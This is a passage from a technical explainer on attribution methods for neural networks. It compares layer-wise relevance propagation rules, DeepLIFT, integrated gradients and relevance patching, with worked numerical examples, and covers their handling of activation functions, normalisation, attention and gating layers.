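| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the ordinary networks, gradient times input was a very poor substitute for integrated gradients, though it takes less computation. The small differences that remain in the networks without biases come from approximating the integral with a sum.

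The saving in computation matters most when attribution is part of training, for example when developers penalise a model for relying on features it should ignore. Hesse and colleagues found that expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines, needed about 32 samples to match their method on a medical dataset. With that many samples, training a ResNet-50 on a single GPU would take about 130 times as long. Bias-free networks also cope better with low contrast, because darkening an image by a constant factor scales all the class scores equally and leaves the top class unchanged.

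Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less general than other gradient-based methods. It fixes the baseline at zero, which can undervalue dark pixels, and a bias-free network must output zero for an input of zero. The approach also has to be in place before training, so explaining an existing network with biases would require training a replacement, and the attributions would describe the replacement.

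## Why does relevance propagation depend on the activation function?

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs. The formula for this division uses only inputs, weights and weighted sums, but the activation function still affects the result because a unit's relevance scales with its output, while the formula divides by the unit's weighted sum. With ReLU, the output and the weighted sum are equal whenever the unit is active. With sigmoid, the output can be hundreds of times larger than the weighted sum, and the relevance scores grow accordingly.

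### How a linear layer divides relevance

Suppose a layer has three inputs with the values 2, 1 and 2, and two units. Unit A has the weights 2, 3 and −1, so the inputs contribute 4, 3 and −2 to its weighted sum, which is 5. Unit B has the weights 1, 0 and 1, so the contributions are 2, 0 and 2 and the sum is 4. The layers above have already given A a relevance of 10 and B a relevance of 4. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides each unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

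Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j, and zⱼ is the unit's weighted sum. Unit A passes relevance of 8, 6 and −4 back to the three inputs, and unit B passes back 2, 0 and 2. The inputs receive 10, 6 and −2 in total, which sum to 14, the same total as before. LRP first sets the output's relevance to the output's score, then repeats this step until it reaches the input features.

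A bias counts as an extra input with the value 1. The relevance assigned to it is not propagated any further, so the features' scores no longer add up to the whole output. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) found that LRP-0 assigned an average of 92% of the output score to the biases of VGG-16 over 200 photographs.

LRP-0 also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If A's contributions were 4, 3 and −6.9, its weighted sum would be 0.1, and LRP-0 would split a relevance of 10 into 400, 300 and −690. The epsilon rule limits this by adding to the denominator a small number ε with the same sign as the weighted sum. With ε = 1, the three scores shrink to about 36, 27 and −63, but they add up to about 0.9 instead of the original 10.

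Other rules favour positive contributions. For unit A, with its original contributions of 4, 3 and −2 and its relevance of 10, the results are:

| Rule | Change to LRP-0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | none | 8 | 6 | −4 | 10 |
| epsilon, ε = 1 | enlarges the denominator by ε | 6.67 | 5 | −3.33 | 8.33 |
| gamma, γ = 1 | multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 6.67 | 5 | −1.67 | 10 |
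| z-plus | ignores negative contributions | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0 | 10 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | divides 20 among positive contributions and −10 among negative ones | 11.43 | 8.57 | −10 | 10 |

In this example, the gamma rule approaches z-plus as γ grows. All the rules except epsilon conserve the total, so a user can't choose among them by checking conservation.

### The Taylor expansion behind the rules

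Deep Taylor decomposition offers a reason for these rules. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line (or flat surface) through a chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at x̃

If x̃ is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Searching for a root of the whole network takes a lot of computation, so the deep version applies the expansion separately at each unit and passes the results down.

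For an active ReLU unit, each choice of root leads to a different rule. Unit A has inputs (2, 1, 2) and a weighted sum of 5. If the root is at zero for all inputs, the terms of the expansion are 4, 3 and −2, as in LRP-0. Lowering only the two inputs with positive weights, each by five sevenths, gives a root at (0.57, 0.29, 2), and these changes account for 2.86 and 2.14 of the 5. A's relevance is twice its weighted sum, so the two inputs score 5.71 and 4.29, as in the z-plus rule. The gamma rule with γ = 1 uses a root where the first two inputs are lowered by twice the fraction applied to the third.

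This argument works for ReLU, which reaches zero and is linear wherever it is active, so the expansion has no error. Sigmoid and softplus are positive everywhere, so they have no root to expand around. Tanh has a root at zero, but expanding there gives 2 at z = 2, where the true value is 0.96. For GELU, the same expansion gives 1, where the true value is 1.95.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, and reports that the theory does not extend easily to analytic activation functions (those a power series can describe), such as tanh. It also finds that in ReLU networks, the method can produce any explanation if the choice of root may depend on the layer's input. If the root instead stays fixed under small changes to the input, the result resembles gradient times input. The Taylor argument therefore shows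 how one could derive each rule, but is weak evidence that any of them describes the network correctly.

### DeepLIFT and the change from a baseline

DeepLIFT explains how far a unit's output has moved from its value at a baseline, whereas LRP explains the whole output. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) require the contributions to each unit to add up to this change, which amounts to completeness at every unit. They define a multiplier as an input's contribution divided by the input's change from its baseline value. Multipliers combine across layers as slopes do in the chain rule.

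In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At an activation function, the Rescale rule uses the average slope between the baseline and the input:

m = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's weighted sum at the baseline. If z and z̄ are almost equal, the software uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) shows the advantage of the Rescale rule. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Gradient times input gives each feature a score of 0 because the gradient at the input is zero. Occlusion also gives each a score of 0 because removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1. The weighted sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale rule uses a multiplier of 0.5 and gives each feature a score of 0.5.

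The Rescale rule also avoids sudden jumps in scores. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1, it gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10, although the output has risen by only 0.1. The Rescale rule, with a baseline of zero, gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

The Rescale rule can still give a relevant feature a score of zero when contributions cancel. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both Rescale and integrated gradients assign 0 to x₁ and the whole output of 1 to x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. It gives both features 0.5. But RevealCancel can also assign scores to weak signals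 that a unit's threshold is meant to suppress. In a test on simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers.

### Both methods are gradients with a different slope

Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are both forms of gradient times input in which another number replaces the slope of each activation function. For LRP, the proof takes a few lines if ε is small enough to ignore. Write each unit's relevance as its output times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼmⱼ. At the network's output the relevance equals the output, so the factor is 1. Because aⱼ = f(zⱼ), the relevance of input i one layer down is

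Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · f(zⱼ) · mⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (f(zⱼ) / zⱼ) · mⱼ

The input's factor is therefore mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · mⱼ. This is the chain rule for the gradient, with f(zⱼ)/zⱼ in place of the slope f′(zⱼ). Repeating this step down to the features gives each feature's relevance as its value times a modified gradient. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the average slope from the Rescale rule, and multiplies by the feature's change from the baseline instead of its value.

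LRP software often passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which may look like a neutral choice. It amounts to using the ratio f(z)/z, because the layer below then divides by z. At z = 0.1, the three quantities are:

| Activation function | Slope f′(z) | LRP ratio f(z)/z | DeepLIFT slope, if z̄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| sigmoid | 0.249 | 5.2 | 0.250 |
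| softplus | 0.525 | 7.4 | 0.512 |
| GELU | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| SiLU | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP-0 therefore equals gradient times input in any network whose only activation function is ReLU, even if the network uses max pooling. The result also holds for other piecewise linear activation functions if each piece lies on a line through the origin, as in leaky ReLU. *Not Just a Black Box* states the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. ReLU6, for example, stops rising at an output of 6, so at z = 8 its ratio is 0.75 but its slope is 0.

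Because of this equality, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient times input in ReLU networks, including the jumps. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to photographs, the LRP-0 maps for VGG-16 changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for z-plus.

They also blurred patches of the image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two class-score curves. A random map scored about 0, LRP-0 scored 0.053 and z-plus scored 0.431. Some of z-plus's advantage probably comes from outlining the main object, whichever class the user asks about. Its maps ranked the pixels almost identically for the top class and the runner-up, with a rank correlation of 1.00 compared with 0.76 for LRP-0.

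### Why the activation function should pass through zero

The ratio f(z)/z stays finite near z = 0 only if f(0) = 0. Sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for any small z, so its ratio is 5.2 at z = 0.1 and about 50 at z = 0.01. Only ε stops the ratio from growing further as z approaches 0. At z = −0.1 the ratio is −4.75, although sigmoid's slope is always positive. A small change in the weighted sum can therefore reverse the sign of everything the unit passes back.

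LRP depends on the activation function because it divides a unit's whole output among its inputs, including any part they did not produce. A sigmoid unit, for example, outputs 0.5 even when its weighted sum z is zero. ReLU and tanh output zero when z is zero, so for them f(z)/z is the average slope of the activation function f between 0 and z. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT give the same attributions if every activation function passes through zero, the network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros. Under these conditions LRP also satisfies completeness.

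They tested this on handwritten digits, using a fully connected and a convolutional network with each of four activation functions. All eight networks classified between 97.9% and 99.1% of the test digits correctly, so poor accuracy can't explain differences between the maps. For about a thousand inputs, they drew 100 random pixel sets of each size, set those pixels to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the pixels' scores.

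Epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input with ReLU, as the proof requires. It failed with sigmoid and softplus, and its maps concentrated the scores on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues report no such failure for tanh. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely with each other across the activation functions. Ancona and colleagues offer the large ratio only as a likely explanation for the failure and did not isolate it experimentally, but the arithmetic above makes it convincing.

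DeepLIFT can avoid this failure by subtracting the output at the baseline, which lowers sigmoid's multiplier at z = 0.1 from 5.2 to 0.25 if z̄ is 0. An LRP user can get the same effect by writing sigmoid as 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2) and moving the first 0.5 into the next layer's biases. The network's output stays the same, but the biases now receive the constant's share of the relevance. If the sigmoid is the network's final step, it is simpler to start propagation from the weighted sum before it, as *Not Just a Black Box* recommends.

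### GELU and SiLU

The ratio of output to input is Φ(z) for GELU and σ(z) for SiLU, and both always lie between 0 and 1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that LRP needs no ε at these functions because when z is zero, the output is also zero and there is no relevance to pass back.

However, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient times input, because the slope has a second term. At z = −1, GELU's ratio is 0.159 and its slope is −0.083. In the small network from the first section, with SiLU in place of ReLU, gradient times input gives 4.79 and 1.96, which add up to 6.75, more than the output of 6.52. LRP-0 gives 5.42 and 1.10, which add up to exactly the output because the network has no biases.

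The rules that favour positive contributions can assign relevance to the wrong input when the activation function outputs negative numbers, as GELU and SiLU can. SiLU falls as low as −0.278, at z ≈ −1.278, according to *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025). In the small network, the second hidden unit has the weighted sum x₂ − x₁ = −1, which SiLU turns into −0.27. The unit's weight to the output is −3, so it raises the output by 0.81. This is mainly because x₁ makes the weighted sum negative; without x₁, the unit would lower the output by 2.19. But z-plus ignores x₁'s contribution of −2 to the weighted sum and gives the whole 0.81 to x₂. In a ReLU network, the unit would output zero and have no relevance to divide.

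The gamma rule can reverse the signs of the scores. Suppose a unit's two inputs are GELU outputs of −0.15 and −0.1, with weights of 4 and −8. They contribute −0.6 and 0.8, for a sum of 0.2, and LRP-0 divides a relevance of 1 into −3 and 4. With γ = 1, the positive weight doubles, so the contributions become −1.2 and 0.8, their sum becomes −0.4, and the scores become 3 and −2. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by assuming that every denominator is positive. It presents the framework as applicable to any architecture, but this assumption can fail with GELU outputs.

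*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) calls LRP incompatible with GELU. That is true of these rules, but LRP-0 is compatible with it. The paper's workaround keeps only the non-negative products of input and weight. If all the contributions to a unit are negative, none are kept, and the unit's relevance can't be passed back to its inputs.

Gibaru and Nyiri measured this loss on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier with GELU, layer normalisation and skip connections. Z-plus lost a median of 45% of the output score at skip connections that add two negative numbers. They added a fallback that divides the relevance among the negative contributions when there are no positive ones. This restores the total, but it would not correct the SiLU example above, where the fallback never applies because x₂'s contribution is positive.

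A rule for that case has to account for the sign of the weighted sum. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised gamma rule that treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so that negative contributions mainly explain a negative weighted sum. The rule requires f(0) = 0, which GELU and SiLU satisfy and sigmoid does not.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the maps from LRP-0 and gradient times input had a rank correlation of only 0.12. In the blurring test, LRP-0 and Z-plus with the fallback both scored 0.216, while gradient times input scored 0.063. The ratio may therefore be a better choice than the true slope for such networks, but the test doesn't isolate GELU's effect, because the LRP version also held the standard deviations in layer normalisation constant. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 conserved the total, but its positive and negative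 scores grew until their absolute values added up to 21 times the output.

### Products of two varying quantities

The proof by Ancona and colleagues covers layers that compute weighted sums and then apply an activation function to each. It does not cover layers that multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, such as h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) from the first section. The problem is clearest where the two features differ, such as at (3, 2), where both factors equal 2 and the output is 4. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0, the scores should add up to 4.

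DeepLIFT in the modified-gradient form uses average slopes at the two ReLUs but the ordinary gradient at the product. The first ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 while x₁ rises from 0 to 3, so its average slope is 2/3. The gradient of the product with respect to this output is the other ReLU's output, 2. The score is therefore 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and, similarly, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂. These scores add up to 8, twice the network's output, because each factor is credited with the whole product.

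Integrated gradients follow the line (3α, 2α) from the baseline to the input. The first factor is zero until α reaches 1/3, and from then on the gradient is 2α for x₁ and 3α − 1 for x₂:

- x₁: 3 × ∫ 2α dα = 3 × (1 − 1/9) = 8/3
- x₂: 2 × ∫ (3α − 1) dα = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

Both integrals run from 1/3 to 1, and the scores add up to 4.

The failure also matters in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT in this form gave no meaningful results for an LSTM (a common recurrent network with gates) that classified film reviews.

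The error comes from using the gradient at the product, and a separate product rule corrects it. *Not Just a Black Box* had already given such a rule in 2016, for the first version of DeepLIFT. Under this rule, the multiplier for one factor is the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and at the input. In the example this average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for both factors, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x₂ gets 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

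The repaired scores of 2 and 2 still differ from the integrated gradients scores of 8/3 and 4/3. Both pairs add up to 4, so completeness does not favour either. The product rule uses only the values at the two endpoints, while integrated gradients also depend on the gradients between them, including the stretch where the first factor is still zero.

LRP requires the same choice, and its developers have made it differently. *MambaLRP* (2024) gives each factor of a gate half of the relevance. Xiong and colleagues describe another LRP rule, which gives all of the relevance to the signal and none to the factor that gates it.

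## What rules do attention, normalisation and gating layers need?

LRP's basic rule covers layers that compute weighted sums with fixed weights. Transformers and other recent networks also contain three operations that it does not cover. Attention and gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Softmax, which produces the attention weights, makes each output depend on every input. Normalisation layers divide each activation by a statistic of the whole list of activations, such as the standard deviation. Gradient times input is defined for all three, but its scores generally don't add up to the output, so researchers have written separate propagation rules for them.

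### Why normalisation destroys relevance

A normalisation layer keeps activations in a stable range by dividing them by their overall size. A simplified layer with two inputs has the first output

y₁ = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

At (3, 4) the denominator is 5, so y₁ is 0.6. The gradient is 0.128 for x₁ and −0.096 for x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. They add up to zero, although the output is 0.6.

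The scores cancel because the output does not depend on the scale of the input. Doubling both inputs leaves y₁ at 0.6, and so does multiplying them by any other positive number α, so F(αx) = F(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to α, at α = 1, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so those scores sum to zero for every function with this property, at every input where the gradient exists.

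In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant c under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so a small fraction of the total relevance passes through. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate this fraction for LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The fraction is c / (c + variance), or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and c = 0.000001. Individual scores can still be large, because only their sum shrinks this much.

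Integrated gradients still satisfy completeness here, but they become hard to compute and interpret. With an input of (3, 4), a baseline of zero and c = 0.000001, about 98% of the rise in y₁ happens in the first thousandth of the path. A sum over 300 evenly spaced points recovers less than 1% of the rise. The exact scores are 3.75 for x₁ and −3.15 for x₂. Raising c to 0.00001 barely changes the output but changes the scores to 3.31 and −2.71.

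Ali and colleagues solve the problem by holding the denominator fixed during the backward pass. The example then becomes the linear formula y₁ = x₁/5, which assigns the full 0.6 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. In code, this takes one instruction that marks the denominator as a constant. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so LRP's basic rule covers that part of LayerNorm.

The fix restores the total by ignoring each input's effect through the denominator. In the example, setting x₂ to 0 would raise y₁ from 0.6 to 1, but the fix gives x₂ a score of 0. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. This adds little support, because the expansion leaves a large remainder and they assign all of it to the one input that is left, so the requirement to conserve relevance determines the result.

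The rule helps in tests. Ali and colleagues replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, restored the words from most to least relevant, and tracked the model's probability for the correct class. A higher average means the method ranked the important words nearer the top. On one set of film reviews, gradient times input averaged 0.847. Holding only the attention weights fixed raised this to 0.855, holding only the LayerNorm denominator fixed raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The normalisation rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets, which also included molecules and handwritten digits.

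### Two treatments of attention

For each token j, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token i:

Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ, where A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The attention weights A come from comparing token j's query vector (a row of Q) with each token's key vector (a row of K, of length d). Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the tokens' activations, so a token can affect the output through both its value and the attention weights.

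Conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, is the method of Ali and colleagues. It treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the head an ordinary linear layer:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Here p is a position within the value vector. The queries and keys receive no relevance.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights:

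R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Without the 2, the total would double, as in the product example from the previous section.

Suppose a token's output combines two values, 4 and 2, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If its relevance is also 3.5, the two methods divide it as follows:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Total |
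|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

AttnLRP then has to pass the weights' share of 1.75 back through the softmax. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives each softmax input zᵢ the relevance

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

Softmax inputs of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first input receives relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21, and the second receives 0 because its value is 0. The remaining 1.54 reaches neither input. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, because softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance at the product but not at the softmax. It splits the relevance that reaches the softmax inputs equally between the queries and the keys.

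Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance causes a worse problem. Earlier methods either passed each weight's relevance to the matching softmax input or spread the missing relevance equally over the inputs. In the example, both would give relevance to the second input, whose value is 0, and the next step would divide by that 0. Sigmoid caused the same problem in the previous section because its output at zero is also nonzero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both approaches on a question to Llama 2, the scores reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, compared with about 4 for CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

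AttnLRP needs only one modified backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of this pass to score the inputs of forecasting models.

### The case for each treatment

Ali and colleagues argue for fixing the attention weights so that relevance is conserved. Under a simplifying assumption, they prove that gradient times input adds extra relevance at an attention head whenever the softmax inputs vary together with the token activations, which is likely because the softmax inputs are computed from those activations. Some heads then count for too much in the explanation and others for too little. Fixing the weights removes the extra term, avoids approximating the softmax, and takes no longer to run than gradient times input.

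Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the model's computation because it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. A word in a question may matter mainly because it directs attention, through the queries and keys, to a particular number in a passage. They gave Llama 2 a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high climbers got in 1922. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the passage, while CP-LRP concentrated its scores on the marker at the start of the text.

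They also replaced CP-LRP's rules with their own in one type of layer at a time. For Llama 2, the score is the difference in the model's output between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. For the other two models, it is the share of questions for which the token rated most relevant was part of the answer.

| Rules | Llama 2-7b, film reviews | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
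|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP in all layers | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| also in gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| also in expert routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

AttnLRP's attention rules improved every score, but they account for only about half of the gain on Llama 2 and less than half on Mixtral. The rest comes from how the methods handle gated feed-forward layers and the routing step that weights Mixtral's experts. Ali and colleagues had not discussed either, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP to cover them. The overall gap between the methods is therefore weaker evidence about the attention rules than it seems.

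On an ordinary vision transformer, AttnLRP scored only slightly higher than CP-LRP (6.19 against 6.06) once both used the gamma rule in their linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models if speed matters.

The ranking also depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that CP-LRP agreed with the effects of removing one token at a time better than AttnLRP did. Both methods may be incomplete, since *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP rules for transformers overlook positional encodings, which carry information about token order.

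### Gates in recurrent networks

The idea of giving no relevance to a controlling factor is older than CP-LRP. It comes from work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory c:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

The new signal z usually comes from a tanh. The forget gate f and the input gate i come from sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old memory and the new signal, respectively, to keep. All of these quantities except the initial memory depend on the input.

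*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) gives the signal all the relevance when a gate multiplies a signal, and gives the gate none. Suppose the old memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the new signal is 0.4 and the input gate is 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. If its relevance is 2, the old memory receives 1.8 and the new signal 0.2. The gates still affect this split by changing the size of each product.

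*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) later justified the rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands a function around a nearby point where it is zero. The product here is σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s), where z_g and z_s are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only when z_s = 0. The nearest such point leaves z_g unchanged and sets z_s to zero, so the expansion assigns all the relevance to the signal.

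This justification depends on the gate's activation function. The gated feed-forward layers in Llama 2 use SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero. The product can then be zero because either the gate or the signal is zero, so the argument no longer rules out giving relevance to the gate.

The 2017 experiment compared LRP with squared gradients on an LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews. LRP's most relevant words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while those from squared gradients included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". Part of LRP's advantage comes from the choice of comparison method, because squared gradients are never negative and so cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. LRP's list also contained "wall", which has no obvious positive meaning.

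Other researchers adopted the rule. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates as weights that change at each step, and cites earlier work suggesting that LRP performs poorly on LSTMs if the gates receive relevance. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports successful uses of the rule on GRUs and QRNNs, two other gated recurrent designs.

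### Gates in state-space models

Mamba is a sequence model whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input, whereas standard attention grows with its square. It also carries a state h from step to step:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In older state-space models, A, B and C are fixed after training, so both lines are linear. In Mamba they depend on the input, which lets the model retain information selectively but turns each term into a product of varying quantities. The block then multiplies y by a gate that uses SiLU.

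*MambaLRP* identifies three places where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance, and gives a rule for each:

- In the state-space step, it holds A, B and C fixed, so that the step becomes linear.
- At SiLU, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as LRP-0 does.
- At the gate, it gives half of the relevance to each factor.

The method thus gives no relevance to the controlling factors in the state-space step, but does give relevance to the gate that follows. An experiment on the gate supports this choice. The scores below again measure the gap between removing the least and the most relevant features first:

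| Treatment of the gate | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each factor | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| No special rule, so relevance doubles | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| All to the signal, as in LSTMs | 1.58 | 3.59 |

The LSTM rule conserves relevance but did worse than leaving the doubling in place, so conservation alone is a poor guide to which rule is best. *MambaLRP* explains the result by arguing that splitting the relevance equally stays closer to the direction of the gradient. The gate's SiLU may also matter, because the Taylor argument for the LSTM rule does not apply to it.

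Removing the state-space rule lowered the score most, from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Removing the SiLU rule lowered it only slightly, to 1.94 and 4.62.

### Relevance patching

Researchers can use the same rules to score components inside a language model, such as a layer or an attention head. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by running the model on two prompts, copying the component's activations from the second run into the first, and recording how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

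Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activations a, the estimate is

(a from the second prompt − a from the first prompt) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the chosen measure of the output and the gradient comes from the first prompt. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed, and it can fail for the same reasons.

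Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with the modified gradient from LRP. Their method, relevance patching, combines several of the rules above:

| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed, as in CP-LRP |
| GELU and SiLU | Use the ratio of output to input |
| Gates | Give half to each factor |
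| Linear layers | LRP-0, epsilon or gamma |

They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. They compared both estimates with the effects they measured with activation patching. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also did better on the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, though its advantage was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

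This is stronger evidence than most tests of LRP rules, because activation patching measures the effect of changing the component. But all the prompts came from three sentence templates, and the comparison changes every rule at once, so it does not show which rule matters most. The normalisation rule is a likely candidate. Neel Nanda, a co-author who had proposed attribution patching in 2022, had already named LayerNorm as a main reason for the method's failures in the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

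In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the small set of internal features that a 70-million-parameter model uses to match verbs to their subjects. The sets found with relevance patching reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed 10 integration steps.

Unlike attribution patching, relevance patching requires someone to choose suitable rules for each model. Lee and Millan Arias try to reduce this work by assigning rules to the elementary operations in the computation graph instead of to whole layers.

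## Can a fixed set of propagation rules cover every architecture?

New architectures mostly rearrange operations that older ones use. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows but computes it with the same matrix products, softmax and reshaping steps as a plain vision transformer. If each of these operations had a propagation rule, LRP would need no new rule for Swin or for any other network built from the same operations.

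Two recent methods use this idea. DynamicLRP (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) has rules for 47 operations in PyTorch's computation graph. HiLRP (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations of vision transformers into four types and gives a rule for each.

### From single operations to the whole network

Both methods aim to conserve relevance at every operation. In a weighted sum without a bias, LRP-0 gives input i the share aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ of unit j's relevance. These shares add up to 1 because zⱼ is the sum of the contributions, so the total stays the same:

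Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ) / zⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

If each operation passes back all the relevance it receives, the total stays the same down to the input features. This is also true when a value feeds two operations, as at a skip connection, because the value receives relevance from both. Any arrangement of such operations therefore conserves relevance.

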